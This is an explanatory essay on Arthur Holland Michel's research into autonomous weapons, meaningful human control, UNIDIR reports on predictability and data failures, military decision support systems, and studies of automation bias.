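# Arthur Holland Michel on autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

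## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and the idea of human control

Arthur Holland Michel is a journalist and researcher who writes about drones, surveillance and the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Holland Michel founded the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College, in New York State, and co-directed it from 2012 to 2020. Holland Michel's first book, *Eyes in the Sky* (2019), is about Gorgon Stare, a system for watching wide areas from the air. Holland Michel then worked at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), writing on why AI weapons are hard to predict, and became a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs. According to the Carnegie Council's profile, *Arthur Holland Michel*, Holland Michel has also done research with the think tank Chatham House and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva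 body that promotes the laws of war, or international humanitarian law (IHL).

Much of this writing concerns weapons that find and attack targets without a person choosing each one, and the demand that people keep "meaningful human control" over them. By 2020, states had been debating that demand at the UN for six years.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human input. The term in UN documents is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. One example is the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars. It is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until its sensor finds a target. A crew sets the search area and launches it. If a radar there switches on and its signal matches a pattern stored in the weapon, the Harpy flies into the radar and explodes. A newer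 model can search for up to nine hours. The crew chooses the area and the type of target, but nobody looks at the particular radar and decides to destroy it.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes the same mechanism in all autonomous weapons. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed or radio signals, the system compares the reading with a general "target profile", and a match triggers the strike. The users therefore do not choose, and probably will not know, which object will set the weapon off, or exactly when and where. This mechanism does not require AI, so landmines fit the definition, as do the ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

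A remotely piloted drone does not fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, even if it navigates on autopilot, because a person picks the target and releases the weapon. By October 2012 British forces had used 293 Hellfire missiles and 52 laser-guided bombs from their Reaper drones, and the government assured parliament that "all weapons employment depends upon commands from the flight crew". The statement appears in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British weapons policy by the British NGO Article 36. Software that only suggests targets to a human decision-maker also falls outside the definition, though it raises other problems.

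Militaries have so far typically used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and an operator who can step in supervises almost all of these weapons. The ICRC worries that these limits are loosening as armed forces develop swarms, bring AI into targeting and widen the range of targets such weapons may attack.

### How the Geneva talks work

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. One protocol, from 1995, bans lasers designed to blind. Informal talks began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the discussions since 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every state in the treaty, as well as observer states, international organisations and NGOs.

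Decisions need consensus, so in practice any one state can block a treaty or demand weaker wording in return for its assent. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin give two examples in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a yearbook chapter on the 2019 session. Almost every delegation wanted the group to meet for thirty days over the next two years. Russia alone objected, citing the convention's poor finances, and asked for twenty. The group got ten days in 2020 and a promise of between ten and twenty in 2021. In the second example, the United States insisted that the 2019 report drop "human control" as a stand-alone term, although earlier GGE reports had used the phrase. It was removed despite complaints from Brazil and Costa Rica. Objecting states do not always get their way, however. The word "development" was added to the group's mandate despite Russia's resistance.

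The states were able to agree on eleven guiding principles, which the CCW's annual meeting adopted in November 2019. Ten of them dated from the year before. The first affirms that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons. Principle (b) holds that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained" throughout the weapon's life cycle, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Principle (d) calls for a responsible chain of human command and control. Principle (c), the only new one, allows "human–machine interaction" to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, so long as the use of the weapon complies with the law.

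The eleven principles commit states to less than they appear to. Responsibility means answering for a strike afterwards, which a commander can do without having known that it was about to happen. The principles do not specify how much a person must know about a target, or how close to the moment of attack that person must decide. The Arms Control Association reported that states at the same meeting could not agree to begin a formal process towards a legal instrument. France and Germany presented the principles as a political declaration in its own right, which Article 36 (2019) criticised.

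### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36, named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons, coined "meaningful human control" in its 2013 paper in response to confusion in British policy. A defence minister had just told the House of Lords that weapons "will always be under human control". Yet a 2011 doctrine note from the same ministry had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and an entirely legal one if the controlling system could be shown to weigh the legal principles properly. Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, so a promise of "human control" alone excludes almost nothing. It asked that the people planning an attack have adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing each object as a target, and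 the likely effects; that a human operator take a positive step to start the attack; and that those who assess the information and carry out the attack be accountable for the outcome.

The full demand was for control "over individual attacks", and the words "individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful". Richard Moyes, the group's managing partner, explained why in a background paper for the Geneva talks (Article 36, 2016). Under IHL, commanders apply their legal judgement to each attack, which may include several strikes on several objects but needs some limit in space and time. If a weapon hits each vehicle in a group of fighting vehicles inside a small area that the commander knows well, one judgement can reasonably cover all the strikes. If the vehicles spread out over country the commander knows less and less about, that judgement eventually becomes meaningless, though the law does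 not specify at what point. Moyes feared that autonomy would stretch the idea of "an attack" until a commander could approve a whole operation on its broad expected results, even if it contained strikes that would each be unlawful on their own. Human Rights Watch (2016), the campaign group, likewise wanted people to control each attack as well as the overall operation.

In the Geneva talks most states have said "human control", while a few have preferred "intervention" or "judgment", and Human Rights Watch (2018) found that they variously added "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate". The United States has resisted the term "human control" most firmly. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and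 Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) defends that wording by first arguing that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgement, pressing the button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike. It adds that taking control away from people can serve their intentions, as when an Air Force system takes over an aircraft that its pilot is about to fly into the ground, then returns control afterwards. It also argues that the right amount of human involvement varies, since a missile-defence gun would be slower and less accurate if it had to wait for a human gunner.

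Moyes had used almost the same button-presser two years earlier, in one of the two premises of the argument *for* meaningful human control. The other premise was that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. Both camps therefore reject token human approval. Heather Roff, who worked with Moyes on the concept from 2014, told delegates in 2016 that the two phrases amount to the same thing. In CERL's *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay written after a 2024 conference in Vienna, Roff was still arguing that control had always meant rules and processes rather than a hand on the trigger. This is persuasive as a reading of the words, but it leaves out what the two sides want to do with them. Article 36 wanted states to settle the elements of necessary control and write a requirement into law. The United States opposed any new international standard,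 arguing that technology would soon make it obsolete, and the word "appropriate" suits a government that wants to decide case by case.

### The complaint that the phrase is too vague

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warned that without a definition the term could end up as "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that shifts the argument to what "meaningful" means. They added that it might even do harm by seeming to solve a problem it had only named. In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini agreed that the requirement was then little more than an empty box. A precise definition can also be too strict. Scharre noticed that one set of minimum standards suggested at the CCW in 2014 would have failed many existing weapons that nobody objects to.

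Defenders of the phrase answer that law often works with broad terms. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) gives the example of "unnecessary suffering", which treaties rely on but do not define. Moyes added that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until somebody spelled out what control has to include. That is fair, but somebody still has to define those requirements.

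Critics also began to define meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre proposed three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to be sure they are acting lawfully; and designers, testers and trainers have done their part to keep the weapon controllable. Amoroso and Tamburrini described five levels, from most to least human control. At the first, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program offers alternative targets and a person chooses. At the third, the program selects the target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program attacks unless a supervisor vetoes it. At the fifth, it attacks with nobody involved after activation. They would make the first two levels the default for every weapon and let states agree on exceptions. For example, Iron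 Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets, could operate at the fourth level because it is purely defensive.

A well-trained crew that launches a Harpy over empty desert, knowing that the only radars there belong to the enemy, could plausibly meet Horowitz and Scharre's definition. The same launch falls at the bottom of Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, and they treat loitering as a compelling reason to demand more human control. People can define "meaningful human control" well enough, but they define it differently. The phrase's looseness, which Amoroso and Tamburrini call "constructive ambiguity" and count as a merit, allowed states to keep talking without facing the difference.

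### Three duties in the laws of war

The disagreement matters because IHL places three duties on anyone who attacks. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions include verifying the target, choosing means that spare civilians, and calling the attack off if the facts change.

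The case for human decisions about distinction rests on how quickly a target's status can change. A warship is a military objective by its nature, but a house becomes one only through its use, and a soldier who surrenders or lies wounded is no longer a lawful target. A target profile built from shapes and heat readings is poorly suited to detecting such changes, and the ICRC considers autonomous attacks on people difficult, if not impossible, to reconcile with the rule. Proportionality poses a different difficulty, since no formula determines how much civilian harm is too much. Article 36 argued in 2013 that weighing this harm against military advantage "requires a moral judgment", which better software would not turn into a technical problem. Human Rights Watch (2019) added that a machine would have to do this weighing in unforeseen situations. The treaty text on precautions refers to "those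 who plan or decide upon an attack". Moyes read this as meaning people, who must also be able to cancel or suspend an attack they have begun.

In its reply, the United States agreed that commanders must make the legal judgements, but argued that they can do so in advance and that the machine need not make any. It reasoned that using a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters compound is much like shelling the compound with artillery, and that a weapon can be tuned to search only for signals that civilian equipment does not give off. A later American paper, United States (2019), went further and held that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties. The argument is strong for radars but weaker for trucks, buildings or people, where the same reading may come from a soldier or a civilian.

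The ICRC holds that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must be satisfied that every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The crew of a Harpy may therefore have to judge at launch whether any strike it could make over the next nine hours would be lawful. They can do this only to the extent that they can predict what the weapon will encounter and how it will respond.

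## Why control depends on prediction and understanding: the UNIDIR reports of 2020 and 2021

In two reports for UNIDIR, Holland Michel examined how far anyone can make such predictions. *The Black Box, Unlocked*, published on 22 September 2020 while the GGE was meeting in Geneva, examines what it means for a military AI system to be predictable and understandable. *Known Unknowns*, published on 17 May 2021, covers the data these systems take in and the failures that bad data cause. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of the institute's research for the GGE, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) connected both subjects to human control. They wrote that any form of control works only if people can understand and anticipate the system well enough.

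### What the two words mean

Predictability is how far people can anticipate what a system will do in given conditions. Understandability is how far they can grasp how and why it behaves as it does. In its abstract of the 2020 report, UNIDIR (2021) wrote that AI "should do what we expect it to do", and for intelligible reasons.

A system can be predictable without being understandable, or the reverse. The philosopher Nathan Wood, in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), quotes Holland Michel's definition of a black box as "a system for which we know the inputs and outputs" but cannot see the process in between. If a black box behaves the same way through thousands of trials, its users may predict it well without being able to explain it. Conversely, an engineer can read every rule in a simple program and still not know what it will do, because nobody knows what it will encounter.

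Holland Michel gave the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. Even if the drone is exceptionally reliable and its makers know how it responds to any given obstacle, its operators cannot tell what it will do next, because they have not seen the tunnels. Holland Michel called this "inherent operational unpredictability" and held that every autonomous system has some degree of it, because people build these systems for situations that the operators cannot anticipate.

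Holland Michel described a further difficulty with machine learning in the Carnegie Council webinar *Machines mystérieuses* (2020). Older AI followed rules of the form "if this happens, do that". Newer systems work by probabilities that even specialists struggle to explain. A person faced with something wholly new may admit to not knowing what to do, while a machine learning system "might just barge ahead".

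Predictability and understandability depend on the user and the surroundings as well as the machine. An explanation that satisfies an electrical engineer may mean nothing to the person operating the system. The same Harpy is fairly predictable over a desert where the crew knows every radar, and much less so over a region nobody has surveyed. A manufacturer therefore cannot list a weapon's predictability on a data sheet the way it can list its range.

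People need the two qualities at different times. Before use, the officials reviewing the weapon and the commanders planning with it have to anticipate its behaviour. During use, an operator has to tell whether it is acting sensibly or working from bad data. Afterwards, investigators have to find out why it acted as it did, and whether those in charge could reasonably have expected the result and took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm.

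The report ended with five avenues for action, listed in *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*. Holland Michel advised governments and experts to adopt a common vocabulary, learn from civilian work on the problem, study what makes a level of predictability or understandability appropriate, develop standard measures for both, and assess whether training and testing can prepare people for systems that remain partly unpredictable. These are mostly research tasks. A treaty could have required "sufficient predictability" in 2020, but nobody could have measured whether a weapon had it. When Holland Michel spoke at a side event to the GGE a year later, UNIDIR (2021) still listed measurement among the open questions. The vocabulary has not settled either. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Branka Marijan finds that participants in international debates use "transparency"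 variously for explainability, understandability, predictability and reliability.

### Whether soldiers need explanations

Wood accepts that soldiers must be able to predict their weapons but doubts that they need to understand them. Many autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radars, contain little or no AI, so their workings are not opaque. A soldier who knows when such a weapon works and when it fails can use it responsibly without knowing why. Wood compares more advanced systems to animals in combat roles and recommends that soldiers and machines train together until the soldiers can anticipate what the machines will do.

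Wood also responds to the tunnel example, arguing that a commander who sends soldiers into the same tunnels cannot say exactly what they will do either. For Wood, the test is whether people can predict how the system will respond to a particular input.

Explanations are no use if nobody supervises the weapon after launch to read them. If somebody does, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a long one takes more time than the fight allows. Explanations can even do harm. Wood repeats an example from the researcher Cynthia Rudin, which *The Black Box, Unlocked* also covers. An image-recognition program produced a heat map of the parts of a dog photograph that counted as evidence for "Siberian husky". The heat map for "transverse flute" looked almost the same. Anyone who saw only the husky map would have thought the program was working from good evidence.

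Wood and Holland Michel disagree less than it first appears. Wood agrees that explanations help the engineers who design a system and those who investigate its mistakes, so the dispute is about the soldier in combat. Wood's objection is strong when the soldier has seconds to decide, but weaker when the data are bad. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an experiment in which researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition program classified the apple as an iPod. Someone who had worked with the program for months might have predicted well how it handled other apples and still been wrong about this one. An explanation that highlighted the label would have exposed the fault at a glance.

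Practice seems to match Wood's view. *Who is Responsible?* (2025), a survey of work on responsible generative AI, found that explainability requirements in defence emphasise tracing decisions after an operation more than helping the user understand them.

### Four ways the data can be wrong

An autonomous system acts on the data its sensors collect. Holland Michel (2021) therefore began *Known Unknowns* by explaining that these data must be complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data developers used to build and test the system. War makes this difficult because conditions change quickly and the enemy interferes on purpose. The most common problems are incomplete, low-quality or false data, and a mismatch between development and deployment.

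Incomplete data could defeat the popular compromise of allowing autonomous weapons to attack only other machines. Holland Michel told Popular Science that if such a weapon collected incomplete data about a building and attacked personnel as a result, "you're back to square one".

*Low-quality data* have already contributed to deaths. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (Holland Michel, 2024) cites drone strikes that hit civilians because the camera's resolution was too low for the operators to see that the people on screen were not soldiers. Humans were flying those drones, but software would have received the same blurred images.

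*False data* may come from an enemy, a practice known as spoofing. Researchers put tape on a 35 mph sign so that the 3 looked a little more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85. The labeled apple is another example. Popular Science described a hypothetical bomb-clearing robot that passes over an obvious booby trap because somebody has written "soccer ball" on it.

*A mismatch between development and deployment* arises when the battlefield differs from the test range. A camera trained in desert glare might misread a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. In a video presentation in October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company boasted that a targeting algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but the software marked a person walking through a parking lot and a tree as identical targets. Popular Science cites this as an example of field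 data being messier than laboratory data, though one video cannot establish the cause. Such an error could make a weapon waste ammunition on trees or fire at people it should not target.

If testers discover that a camera confuses trees with people, soldiers can watch for it. Holland Michel was more concerned about faults that never appear in testing, such as an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for a group of people. These are the "known unknowns" of the title, because people can be certain that some failure will occur but cannot foresee its form or timing. UNIDIR's press release (2021) quoted Holland Michel as saying that autonomous systems are unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unique" is too strong, since other complex machines also fail in ways that nobody foresaw. But an autonomous weapon has more opportunities to fail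 than a bomb that falls on fixed coordinates, because it has to interpret a far greater variety of situations.

### How one error reaches the soldiers

Such a failure can kill people even when the weapon itself is not autonomous. Holland Michel gave Popular Science the example of a reconnaissance drone that receives false signals from an enemy, or whose sensors return bad data. Its software then classifies an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers have no particular reason to doubt this assessment, and in a fast-moving fight they may not have time to check the data behind it. They attack and kill civilians, believing that they had taken care to avoid them.

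In 2024 Holland Michel described the same process with more steps. A faulty detection during analysis leads planners to overestimate a target's military value. Commanders then send forces against it, and those forces kill nearby civilians or their own side's troops. Each person may have acted sensibly on the information they received.

Spazian and colleagues added that machines can pass errors to each other, for instance within a swarm, and create unintended feedback loops. Backup systems may help, but they also make the overall system more complex and can encourage operators to trust it too much (automation bias).

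### What a legal review would have to establish

States must legally review any new weapon, and Spazian and colleagues describe what that review would involve for an autonomous one. Reviewers would have to measure how reliably the weapon performs where the military intends to use it, and find out what could make it fail, including enemy tampering with its data. They would also have to model the possible failures and their effects, and confirm that the training and test conditions closely match the intended battlefield. They would need to judge whether the people involved could anticipate a problem or respond to it.

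According to *Known Unknowns* and an earlier UNIDIR study, current testing methods do not reliably find a system's weak points, show how likely each one is to matter, or establish that operators could respond properly. If a weapon keeps learning after its review, the findings may need to be revised regularly. States also keep their reviews secret and conduct them differently.

Even a perfect test record can miss a failure rate that matters in use, as a calculation made for this report, not by UNIDIR, shows. If a weapon with a true failure rate of 0.3% were tested 1,000 times, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. Passing all 1,000 tests therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 0.3%, or about 30 failures in 10,000 uses. Lowering that limit to one failure in 100,000 uses would require about 300,000 tests without a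 failure.

Even these figures hold only if the battlefield resembles the tests. If a tenth of real missions take place in fog and none of the tests did, the tests can't be used to estimate how often the system fails in fog, and the overall failure rate could in principle exceed 10%. An enemy who knows the system wasn't tested in fog will also have reason to wait for fog before attacking.

Recent work still reports problems with testing and predicting these systems. *Who is Responsible?* found that no current safety test suite checks whole systems of several autonomous agents for failure, and called this the largest benchmark gap in defence. Only two suites scored above zero for simulating an enemy who adapts. Armed forces may have better unpublished tests, but outsiders cannot rely on them. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still listed poor and biased data and the black-box problem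 as causes of unpredictable outcomes. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warned that AI-powered weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions.

Opacity also remains a legal question. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) opens by asking whether an AI process can count as discriminating in the legal sense if nobody can explain its outcome. On Wood's view it could, as long as people can predict it reliably. However, reviewers cannot yet reliably predict how a learning system will behave in a new environment.

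### Certifying the weapon instead

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, called meaningful human control "illusory" and argued for "meaningful human certification" instead. People would certify that a target is legitimate under specified conditions. Separately, the military and the manufacturer would have to prove that the weapon can identify and hit such targets better than a person could.

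Cummings's case rests on how badly people perform under pressure. In 1994 American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. One government investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. A Tomahawk cruise missile can hit a well-mapped building from more than 1,000 miles away with metre precision by matching the ground below to a stored map, without machine learning. Cummings considers it better than a pilot at hitting such a building. People still have to choose the right building. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because faulty maps and a flawed review had produced the wrong coordinates.

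This is a good argument against counting the mere presence of a human as control, but it is less successful as an alternative to Holland Michel's position, because certification needs the same tests. Cummings admits, "Engineers do not know how to test these systems for possible errors". Vision software based on deep learning can recognise a school bus in its normal position but fail when the bus lies on its side, which is common in war. Cummings therefore wanted humans to keep control for now when targets are moving or unexpected.

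The testing requirement is easier to meet if the weapon is compared with people. If human crews misidentified one target in fifty, 1,000 tests without an error would be more than enough to show that the machine was better, but again only under the conditions tested. *Trust by Design?* (2025) takes an approach similar to Cummings's, calling for trust in military AI to rest on clear claims and evidence, which somebody still has to produce.

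### Who answers for a failure nobody foresaw

Better performance would also leave open the question of accountability when a weapon has failure points that no existing test could have revealed. As Holland Michel put it to Popular Science, "how do you enshrine that accountability?"

Spazian and colleagues set out the problem as a paradox. If the legal review gave a commander no specific reason to expect a certain fault, the commander had no duty to guard against it, and nobody can reasonably blame the commander if it kills civilians. Yet the commander also knew that all autonomous systems fail at some point, which may itself be a reason to have anticipated harm. In 2024 Holland Michel extended the point to engineers, who would have fixed the fault in good faith if they had known of it. The deaths then become a technical error for which nobody is to blame. People can also be blamed unfairly.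 After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, humans were blamed for not responding properly to technical failures that nobody had anticipated.

DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) rejects the idea that AI inherently creates such a gap and attributes any gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that targeting errors usually come from a series of linked human and machine mistakes, so accountability should cover the whole system.

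These replies reduce the paradox without removing it. A commander who cannot foresee a particular fault can still foresee that a fault would do more harm in a crowded town than on the open sea, and a court could judge the decision about where to use the weapon. A court could also judge a ministry's decision to buy a weapon after inadequate tests. The paradox remains when a careful military uses a well-tested weapon in a sensible place and kills civilians anyway. The military can accept responsibility and pay compensation, but it may be unable to name anyone who did wrong.

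Holland Michel's practical advice is close to the DKI APCSS position. Before adopting a system, he says, a military should map how the system and its users might fail, ask of each failure "With whom would the buck stop?", and plan for failures that nobody expected. Cummings would also end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents, which would at least give them a reason to look for faults.

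### Control spread along a chain

Most of these choices happen long before an attack. For this reason, Spazian and colleagues described the human element as "distributed and context dependent". Political leaders, developers, advisers, commanders and operators all contribute. How much control each should have depends on the weapon, the rules for its use, the surroundings, the enemy and the law. A team that plans a strike for days can exercise control differently from a crew responding to a target that has just appeared.

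Part of this account came from exercises that UNIDIR ran with 198 experts from 75 countries between September 2020 and June 2021. The resulting report found that systems that carry out every step of a mission autonomously were probably not feasible, militarily desirable or lawful, but that limited autonomy in specific tasks and conditions could be lawful. The judgement about feasibility concerned the technology of 2021, so it will become outdated sooner than those about military desirability and lawfulness.

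Spreading control among many people may make it harder to work out who is responsible, a problem Holland Michel emphasised more in 2024 than the joint report had in 2021. The "sunrise chart", a diagram that the GGE received in 2018, showed points of human involvement at every stage of a weapon's life, from development to use. Holland Michel warned that more such points do not necessarily mean more accountability. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) adds that the machines involved shape the choices people make.

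Distributed control is also harder to reconcile with Article 36's original demand for control over *individual attacks*. A developer, a reviewer and a minister may each do their part well without knowing anything about the street where a weapon will strike. Unless someone later in the chain knows enough about that street and how the weapon is likely to behave there, nobody has made the legal judgement about that attack.

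## Human judgment when a machine advises or refuses, 2020 to 2026

The person who makes that judgement increasingly gets the target from software. In January 2020, eight months before the first UNIDIR report, Holland Michel wrote in Foreign Policy about algorithms that militaries use in targeting before anyone decides to fire. A person still gives the order, and much of Holland Michel's later work is about how much that person is really deciding.

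### Software that comes before the shot

An early example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to develop algorithms that recognise objects in drone video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, combines data from many sources to help identify targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people in a US Army corps used the system to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the system reportedly got information to senior American commanders in minutes instead of hours or days during the 2026 war against Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper assured the public that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

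Maven is a decision support system. Holland Michel examined such systems in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report the ICRC published in May 2024. These systems display or analyse information or propose ways to reach a goal. They do not make decisions, but they "directly and often significantly influence" the people who do. The strength of that influence depends on what those people can still find out without the machine.

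### The gunsight and the chatbot

Holland Michel's 2023 article for MIT Technology Review, *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines*, opens with two imagined scenes. In the first, a soldier on a rooftop scans a nearby building through a computerised gunsight. Laundry hangs from the balconies. He hears over the radio that his team is about to cross open ground below. A red box appears in the sight, marking a silhouetted figure in a window who seems to be preparing to shoot. The soldier has no clear view, but in his experience the sight is extremely good at spotting enemies. He puts his crosshair on the box and prepares to fire.

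The soldier knows that his team is exposed, that people probably live in the building and that the sight has a good record. He doesn't know what in the image triggered the box. He can look again, but his view will be no better and his team is already moving. If he fires, he answers for the death. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first directed Maven, told Holland Michel that commanders have always understood that somebody will be held responsible.

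Holland Michel then supposes that the figure was a child, and later that it was a sniper after all and the soldier hesitated. In the second case, the soldier's teammates may die because he doubted the machine, as armies tell soldiers to do.

In the other scene, a chatbot alerts a commander that satellites have detected a truck entering a city block designated as a possible staging area for rocket launches. The chatbot has already advised the artillery unit with the highest estimated "kill probability" to take aim and stand by. According to the chatbot, none of the nearby buildings is civilian, though nobody has confirmed this. A drone sent by the system for a closer look shows the truck backing into a narrow passage. The commander is running out of time to hit it and has a glowing button marked "APPROVE FIRE ORDER".

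The commander has more information than the soldier, but most of it is second-hand. The drone shows the truck but not its cargo, and the truck is suspicious mainly because of where it is. The commander could have somebody check the buildings, at the risk of losing the target. Since IHL requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, the commander has a weaker legal position than the soldier. The chatbot had pointed out a check that nobody had made. If the truck turns out to be delivering water pails to a home, the commander can hardly claim to have taken every feasible precaution.

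The scholar M.C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person who pressed the button takes the blame, which protects everyone else in the chain of command. Carol Smith, who helped write AI guidelines for the Pentagon, told Holland Michel that everyone involved should share the responsibility. The law professor Rebecca Crootof replied, in effect, that armies assign little responsibility for accidents in war even today.

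Parts of both scenes already existed in 2023. Fire Weaver, made by the Israeli company Rafael, finds enemy positions, picks the unit best placed to fire and sets a crosshair in that unit's sights. A company video shows the human choosing between "Approve" and "Abort". The US Army said it had cut its targeting cycle from 20 minutes to 20 seconds in live tests.

Holland Michel also found designers who slow things down on purpose, even though militaries buy these tools in large part to save time. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, built a system called URSA that let robots and drones scout for platoons in cities. On the advice of its ethics and legal group, the software labelled people only as "persons of interest", never as "threats". DARPA had first imagined a device on a soldier's wrist, but the group objected that nobody under fire could use it with enough care, so DARPA gave the system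 to a dedicated operator far behind the action. The software company Palantir described "engineered inefficiencies", such as making a user find a second source before acting on a reported enemy movement. Holland Michel noted that Palantir's demonstration video did not appear to include that step.

### Uncertainties, assumptions and biases

Holland Michel published *The Machine Got it Wrong?* in Just Security on the same day as the ICRC report. The article sets out what a person needs to know about a machine's output before acting on it, and sorts this knowledge into uncertainties, assumptions and biases.

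Uncertainties are information missing from the data. An infrared satellite records no colour, and a GPS position is never exact to the millimetre. If colour or exact position distinguishes a military object from a civilian one, the user has to allow for that missing information. Training data can also be incomplete. A system trained without examples of children holding sticks may mistake a stick for a gun.

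Automated systems rely on assumptions to turn data into information. A programmer might write a rule that any object approaching at more than 300 knots is a potential threat, or a machine learning system might learn the same rule from its training examples. In both cases, the rule works badly where airliners fly. Holland Michel cited reports that in Gaza, frequent changes of phone number helped mark people as combatants, although civilians there often changed numbers because they had lost their phones or their service.

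Biases arise when the world a system was built for differs systematically from the one where it operates. Software that treats everyone carrying a gun as a threat will be biased against farmers who carry guns to protect livestock. Holland Michel told readers not to believe anyone who promises to "debias" a system, since every system is biased against someone in some setting.

The same questions apply to the rooftop. The image is a silhouette, so it lacks detail that might distinguish a rifle from a broom. The software presumably treats a certain posture as aiming. People hanging laundry at their windows also raise their arms, so the sight could be biased against the civilians who live in that building. A soldier can't work through this in two seconds, so somebody has to do it beforehand and either tell him where not to trust the box or not issue the sight for that street.

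The main safeguard Holland Michel proposed is to limit a system to situations where its biases are less likely to arise, which requires detailed knowledge of both the system and the place. He also asked militaries to admit that decades of research have not settled how people can account for these problems, especially at speed. He offers no procedure for accounting for them, and calls the training task "a monumental challenge".

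The article's most provocative claim is that "AI systems do not fail". It argues that a computer follows its code unless someone has hacked it or it has malfunctioned, so if soldiers kill a child on its recommendation, people are at fault. This is sound as a point about law, because a machine has no legal duties to breach. But it is misleading about engineering, because a targeting program can follow its code and still do something its developers did not intend, such as confusing sticks with guns. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Holland Michel's account, three years earlier, of failures that are inevitable and unforeseeable. The article concedes that a hidden assumption can leave nobody to hold accountable.

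### Whether people trust the machine too much

Even a well-informed soldier may not use what he knows if he habitually defers to machines. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested for this tendency in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at partly or wholly obscured pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did this ten times after five practice rounds without time limits.

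After most answers, a supposed team member offered advice. The researchers described this adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then change their answer.

Participants switched their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI switched in 20% of cases, compared with 25% of those with a moderate background and 16% of those with the most. They concluded that a little knowledge of AI leads to overconfidence in it, which more knowledge then corrects. Participants switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human, and preferred the AI only when the adviser was still in testing.

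The switching rate is a rough measure of automation bias, because it includes people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. Participants had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, little better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. But the 23% rate understates how persuasive the advice was. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the adviser contradicted about half of all first answers, and people who were told they were wrong may have switched up to 46% of the time.

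Soldiers may behave differently from civilians. Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Their training may explain this, but so may the kind of person who applies to West Point. A short survey taken for bonus marks is also very different from combat.

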